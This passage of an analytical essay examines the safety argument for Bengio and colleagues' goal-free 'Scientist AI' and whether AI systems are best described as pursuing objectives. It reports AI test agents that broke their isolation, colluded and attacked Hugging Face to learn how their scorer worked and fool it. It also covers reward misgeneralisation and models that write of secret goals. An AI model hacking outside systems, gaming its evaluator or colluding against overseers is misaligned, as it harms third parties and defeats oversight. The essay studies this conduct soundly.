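If at most one in a million random predictors in each band is dangerous, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. After training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most $C\times R$, the product of these two numbers, so the average over all the bands is too. The mathematics is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on whether the two numbers are small. Nobody has measured them, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

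### Are dangerous predictors rare?

Bengio and colleagues explain why $R$ should be small by imagining a predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require 100 wrong safety judgements for each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$. They say this is only an illustration and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

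But one flaw could cause all 10,000 errors. Suppose one predictor in a thousand has learned to treat flattery as harmless, and the chatbot harms people by flattering them. Each of those predictors could approve every harmful message, so the dangerous fraction would be at least one in a thousand. The coin agent also made the same mistake on level after level because a single tendency caused it each time.

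Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They say harmful errors can stop being rare if those errors lie along directions in which a network can vary widely with little effect on its loss. This looks like the weakest point of the argument, because neural networks tend to learn general rules, and a wrong general rule produces coordinated errors.

The fraction is also hard to interpret when the loss is low. A random network almost never predicts as well as a trained one, so $R$ covers the rare random networks that do. No one could find enough of these by random sampling to count the dangerous ones.

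### What the argument assumes

The theorem assumes that a finite $C$ exists which holds for every band at every step of training, and that training can't produce any kind of predictor that had zero probability at the start. For the result to be reassuring, $C\times R$ must also be small, and the wider safety argument requires more than this. The tests in the first two rows below come from Bengio and colleagues, and the others are possible ways to check the remaining assumptions.

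| Assumption | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Few randomly initialised predictors in any loss band are dangerous | Search narrow bands for dangerous predictors |
| Training doesn't greatly increase that fraction | Check whether quantities that guide training, such as gradients, distinguish dangerous predictors from safe ones with the same loss |
| Training never responds to the effects of a prediction | Inspect the code, then change the simulated effects of answers and see whether training still produces the same network |
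| The starting probabilities and the data don't favour any particular outcome | Train again on data that another team collected, and compare the estimates of harm |
| A guardrail with exact answers would keep the total harm within the limit | Build a small artificial world in which exact answers are computable, and release long sequences of predictions |

The search in the first row can only count against the argument. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute a claim that they are rare, but finding none might mean the searchers looked in the wrong place. Bengio and colleagues say this kind of test can't certify safety on its own. They also say the formal version of the third assumption is difficult to check from a system's behaviour, though it should be easier to check in the training code.

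The last assumption matters because small risks add up. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and each published prediction adds 0.1 to its log-odds, well below the limit of 1. If these increases add together, fifty predictions raise the chance to about 60%. A rule that checks one prediction at a time would allow all fifty. Designers could instead limit the total risk, one of the options Bengio and colleagues leave for future work.

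The definition of "dangerous" is also limited because it measures harm by the exact answers that follow from the data, not by what is true. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical can explode, a predictor that labels it safe doesn't count as dangerous. The argument also excludes deliberate misuse, questions designed to trick the predictor, and interactions between predictors.

A simpler result holds without the assumption about $C$. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the exact answers, so the system becomes as safe as one that uses exact answers. But this result doesn't establish how much computing power is enough, or whether a network that somebody could train today would be safe.

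Bengio and colleagues report no experiments. They specify what contextualization must achieve but don't give a complete algorithm for it. So there is no evidence yet that their method can produce a capable predictor, or that such a predictor would be less goal-directed than an ordinary language model.

### Would it be useful, and would it arrive in time?

Predictions about a world without the predictor may be less useful than predictions about the real one. If farmers have used the system for ten years to decide what to plant, a forecast of wheat prices in a world where nobody had used it would help them little. The 2026 design avoids this by having the system predict what would happen in the real world if people published a given forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that making such hypothetical predictions accurate is still an open problem.

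People could also build an agent out of the predictor by repeatedly asking it what someone would do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They propose using another copy of the predictor to block harmful questions and answers, and they say laws and treaties will be necessary too. Fornasiere and colleagues want to restrict access, and suggest letting the public ask only factual questions that aren't about how agents behave. This would block "what would an expert chemist do to make this drug?", but also useful questions about how voters will react to a tax or whether patients will take their pills. Somebody who stole the predictor could remove the restrictions.

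Gwern's argument that agents will outcompete tools applies here too, because a scientist has to run experiments and adapt to the results. Bengio and colleagues reply that the whole system can search databases and use other tools while the predictor stays neutral. They would allow tool use only when it makes the answer to the current question more accurate, and they wouldn't train the predictor to influence the world through tools. But according to Fornasiere and colleagues, if two theories explain the past data equally well, the Scientist AI averages them and has no drive to find out which is right. People or other programs would have to decide whether to run an experiment.

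Fornasiere and colleagues rely on a generator for new ideas. It proposes hypotheses and arguments, and a neutral estimator checks them. The generator can be misleading or even self-serving as long as the estimator isn't. This should work well for mathematical proofs, which are much easier to check than to find. It will work less well for a hypothesis that needs new data, because the estimator may be able to give only an uncertain estimate.

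Putting agency in separate code makes it easier to inspect only if the code contains the goals. Bengio and colleagues also allow the code to call an untrusted AI agent and check its proposals with the guardrail. The agent's goals may then be hidden in its weights, as they are in today's agents. The predictor would still be useful as an independent check on the agent if it could predict the effects of the agent's plans.

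The full design may also arrive after companies have built dangerous agents, so Bengio and colleagues are working on several versions at once. The quickest would be a guardrail adapted from an existing language model, while the long-term version would start from a randomly initialized network. But the existing model has already learned to imitate people and may have had reinforcement learning, so the 2026 safety argument doesn't cover the quick version. Bengio and colleagues suggest that experiments with an adapted model could still provide evidence about whether their training method improves safety and reasoning. An experimenter could train two copies of the same model, one on ordinary text and one on contextualized data, and compare how many bank runs their forecasts cause in a simulated economy.

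## Is "pursuing objectives" a useful description of AI systems?

Most AI systems in use today are not the goal-free predictors that Bengio and colleagues want to build, so we need some way to anticipate what they will do. Saying that a system pursues an objective, meaning an outcome in the world that it steers towards, is useful if it predicts the system's behaviour in new situations better than other descriptions that are about as simple. Fitting past behaviour is not enough, because a record of everything the system has done would fit it perfectly. Simplicity matters because every behaviour fits some utility function.

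Suppose the research agent studying the blood-pressure drug finds that its dataset is useless. Someone who thinks the agent is trying to find out whether the drug works might give a 90% chance that it will look for another dataset. Someone who thinks it has a habit of analysing whatever file it receives might say 20%. If the agent does look for another dataset, the odds that it has the goal rather than the habit increase by a factor of 4.5. Three independent successes like this would increase them by a factor of about 91.

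*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* sets a stricter standard, proposing interventions that would distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one. We would need to find such a mechanism to remove a goal from a system, but we can often predict the system's behaviour without finding it.

### Rival descriptions

With a base model, goals help us mainly to predict the characters it writes about, such as the writer of the begging letter. We could also describe the model itself as having the goal of writing predictable text, since its training penalised surprise. If that is right, it should steer every story towards something easy to continue, such as one sentence repeated forever. A model that only matches human writing should include about as many surprises as people do. An experimenter could test which description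 fits by having the model generate long texts, with each token drawn at random according to the model's own probabilities.

For assistants and agents, the idea that the model has a goal of its own competes with at least three other descriptions. The model may be an imitator of characters. It may be a bundle of habits, each of which training strengthened in particular contexts. Or the goal may belong to the whole arrangement of prompt, model and tools. These descriptions often agree about ordinary behaviour, but they differ about what happens when something changes:

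| Description | When the usual route is blocked | When the prompt changes the role or task |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator of characters | It does what that sort of character would do | Its goals change with the character |
| Bundle of habits | It repeats whatever worked near similar cues, even if that is now useless | It changes only if the new prompt triggers other habits |
| Goal of the whole arrangement | It finds another route, as long as it can see the results of its actions | It pursues the new goal with the same weights |
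| Model with a goal of its own | It finds another route | It keeps steering towards the same outcome |

### The assistant as a character

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further on conversations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, argues that this assistant is still a character in a text that the model is writing. It credits the idea to earlier work, including *Simulators* (janus, 2022) and *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan and colleagues, 2023). In its version, the first stage of training teaches the model to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues expect that rewarding an answer will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

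When researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to simple requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. If training only strengthened habits, we would expect more insecure code and little else. The idea that the model learned to play a malicious character and the idea that it acquired a malicious goal both explain the result better, so this experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

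The difference between pursuing an objective and acting as a character is clearer in another experiment. Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states. It is hard to think of an objective that this answer would serve, but it is what we would expect from a character living in the nineteenth century.

The character description also explains how a model can learn from being told about itself. One group trained a model on many sentences stating that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German, but showed it no German replies. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, which a habit formed only through practice couldn't explain.

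Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. A model trained on insecure code doesn't become broadly malicious if the user openly asks for insecure code in each training example. Marks and colleagues explain that writing insecure code on request isn't a sign of bad character. But we would expect the same result if the model were a bundle of habits, because it would have learned to write insecure code only when asked.

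Some of what assistants say is also hard to explain in terms of goals. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Saying this wouldn't help the business, though a human shopkeeper might well say something similar. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon, it sometimes expressed panic and its reasoning seemed to get worse at the same time, which a goal of winning wouldn't explain.

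Still, the Assistant is a character with goals, so we can predict a good deal of its behavior by assuming it is trying to help. If a user asks for a cake recipe and then mentions an egg allergy, the Assistant will probably suggest a substitute. This goal comes from the conversation, and it may have little to do with the preferences researchers elicit by asking a model to rank outcomes. In experiments by Zhou and Ackerman, those preferences barely affected how well models wrote.

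Marks and colleagues don't know whether the Assistant's character explains everything the model does. The underlying model might be like an operating system that runs the Assistant without any purpose of its own, or it might have hidden aims and play the Assistant because this serves them. To look for hidden aims, an experimenter could have the same model play very different characters, such as a tutor, a villain and a bored clerk, and give each a chance to bring about the same outcome that neither its instructions nor its character calls for. If they all steered towards that outcome, a description of the model in terms of its characters would leave out something important.

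### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

The description works best for agents that have tools, and the attack on Hugging Face is a good test of it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and that many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

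Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the program scoring the test worked, so that they could fool it. The agents didn't need to steal the answers, because they already had a way to produce them without solving the tasks. But they believed, wrongly, that the program would check how they had got each answer and disqualify them for cheating.

They used AI agents to classify the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave in their written reasoning around the time they joined. Most of them gave several:

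| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

A description without goals, such as "these agents attack the program in front of them", would not have predicted that they would turn to an outside company that had no part in the test, or when they would start or stop. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join once one of them had found a way in. One of the leading agents seems to have lost interest when a search turned up no link between Hugging Face and the test. It is also hard to explain why agents that already had the answers kept going unless we mention the false belief about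 the scorer.

However, assuming that each agent had the simplest goal, "get a high score on my own task", also leads to wrong predictions. Agents gave away discoveries that didn't help them, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances because the results would help the others. Many had no clear idea of how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Wijk and colleagues couldn't investigate this, but the remark suggests that a habit of teamwork explains part of the behaviour better than any goal about scores.

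Levine accepts that a calculator's goal belongs entirely to its user, but argues that the same is not true of AI agents, and he points out that no human supplied the goal of hacking Hugging Face. He seems right about the choice of target, but the agents chose it to pass a test that OpenAI had set them. Only 25 of the 100 agents cited an assignment from another agent, and many of the rest picked up the project from messages that anyone could read.

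The attack also depended on the agents' ability to communicate, which fits the idea that a goal can belong to a whole system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* recommends studying goal-directed behaviour as something that emerges when many agents interact, instead of assuming that a goal inside each agent causes it. An investigator who searched a single agent's weights for a wish to attack Hugging Face would probably have found nothing, because the agents acquired that aim during the test.

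### Reading motives into text

The main danger of describing AI systems by their goals is that we may read human motives into text that only sounds human. Agents that discovered the other agents wrote things like "OH MY GOD!", and some described their own sacrifices as altruistic. A model that learned to write from people would probably produce such words whether or not anything in it resembles excitement or kindness.

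Marks and colleagues give an example of how little a stated goal can mean. They wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with a plan to make paperclips, a standard goal for dangerous AIs in stories and thought experiments. Its later training is very unlikely to have rewarded any interest in paperclips. The model apparently picked a secret that suited the sort of AI the sentence implied.

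The table of motives has the same weakness. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, and they found that the model they used for the analysis often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. That model was also one of the two that had taken part in the attack. The agents' actions are better evidence than their writing. When an agent sacrifices its own run to get information for others, we can check the sacrifice without trusting the agent's account of why it made it.

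Even an accurate description of an agent's motives can mislead if people take it to describe the agent's permanent character. In a shorter account of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they put great effort into deceiving the scorer. Someone who concluded that these agents "want to deceive" would expect them to lie to people far more often than they did. Focusing on what the agents wanted can also distract from the role of the people who gave them impossible tasks and a way to communicate with each other.

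Finally, the investigators found these goals after the attack, when it is much easier to find a goal that fits. A fairer test would use the goal to predict something new. If the agents attacked because they misunderstood the scoring, then in a sealed copy of the test, agents that understand it should submit their answers and stop. If they still tried to break into other systems, habits or the example of other agents would look like a better explanation.

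### Will competition produce maximisers?

Some researchers expect future systems to pursue objectives much more consistently, because inconsistency is costly. Their argument starts from a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and it assumes four things:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
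- **Transitivity:** an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
- **Continuity:** very small changes in probability don't abruptly reverse a preference.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

If all four hold, there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent likes lottery $L$ at least as much as $M$ exactly when

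$$\sum_\omega L(\omega)\,u(\omega)\;\ge\;\sum_\omega M(\omega)\,u(\omega),$$

where $\omega$ ranges over the outcomes. For example, suppose an agent prefers gold to silver and silver to bronze, and is indifferent between silver for certain and a 60% chance of gold with bronze otherwise. If bronze has a utility of 0 and gold has a utility of 1, silver must have a utility of 0.6. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, because rescaling the utilities doesn't change the preferences.

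An agent that breaks these rules might lose money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If it owns A, it will pay a trader £1 to swap A for C, another £1 to swap C for B, and another £1 to swap B for A. It then has A again but is £3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the swaps. Levine suggests that competition may therefore select for agents that we can model well as maximising an objective, even if nobody designed them that way.

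Shah's objection that every system maximises some utility function applies to this conclusion too. Even the agent that lost £3 maximises one, if we suppose it values having C on Monday, B on Tuesday and A on Wednesday. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that coherence alone is uninformative. The theorem doesn't restrict what the utility function can be about.

Another objection is that the theorem covers only what follows if an agent obeys the four rules, so a separate argument is needed to show that breaking them leads to losing money. Elliott Thornley's "There are no coherence theorems" makes this objection. Defenders reply that they meant only the looser claim that an agent which avoids certain kinds of self-defeating behaviour will be coherent in a corresponding way. That is a reasonable use of the term "coherence theorem", but they still need an argument for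 each rule.

Completeness is the hardest to defend. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still has none when the Paris salary rises by £1. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer Paris once it paid £1 more. A trader could try to exploit the agent by getting it to swap Paris for Rome, and then Rome for Paris with £1 less pay. The agent can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up Paris at full pay, it refuses Paris at lower pay and stays in Rome.

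*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that Petersen (2023) devised a decision rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from all such traps. It also notes that the most extensive defence of the four rules, by Gustafsson (2022), first argues for completeness and then uses it to derive the other three, so the rest of that defence fails if the argument for completeness does. An agent with incomplete preferences can't be a maximiser in the theorem's sense, but it could still pursue a goal, for instance by rejecting every job that pays too little.

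Adam Bales asks whether an advanced system would keep its preferences consistent, even if inconsistency could cost it money. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies that vote this way survive in competitive markets, presumably because few people are in a position to take a board through the whole cycle and charge it for each switch. Swindlers can also get money from a fully consistent victim by lying. Staying consistent also takes computing power and effort that might be more useful elsewhere.

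Competition probably discourages inconsistencies that somebody can easily exploit. A trading program that kept losing £3 in the same way wouldn't last long. But this pressure only removes specific mistakes. It doesn't give a system any particular goal, or require it to have one goal that covers everything it does.

### Longer tasks

A better reason to expect more goal-directed systems is that developers train AI systems, and customers pay for them, to finish longer tasks. If each step of a task has a 2% chance of something unexpected happening, a system will get through 50 steps without a surprise only about 36% of the time, and 500 steps almost never. A system with only fixed habits fails when none of them covers the surprise. Training that rewards finished work should therefore favour systems that notice when one approach is blocked and look for another, and we can predict that behaviour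 well by attributing goals to the system.

The tasks that AI systems can complete have been getting longer quickly. METR measures how long a skilled human would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes about half the time. Levine reports that on software tasks this length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster recently, reaching about sixteen hours by May 2026. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer lengths. As Levine notes, these figures don't show what a goal is or where it is stored.

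As Gwern argued, companies also have a reason to hand more decisions to AI systems. This favours systems that need less supervision, but not every kind of persistence. A customer who uses an agent to fix a website doesn't want it to break into another company to do so. But if a careful agent and a reckless one deliver the same website, the customer may have trouble telling them apart.

We should therefore expect "it is trying to finish the task" to become a better description of agents, at least while they are working on a task. This doesn't mean the underlying model will pursue the same goal in every conversation. The coin agent pursued something other than what it was rewarded for, and Levine notes that nobody has a theory that predicts what a system will pursue from how it was trained.

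Developers could test whether an agent's goal outlasts its instructions. They could cancel a long task halfway through, give the agent an unrelated one, and leave the tools for the old task available. If the goal comes from the combination of prompt, model and tools, the agent should drop the old task. If the agent keeps returning to it, even after the developers clear the old instructions from its prompt and notes, the goal is more likely to be in the weights.
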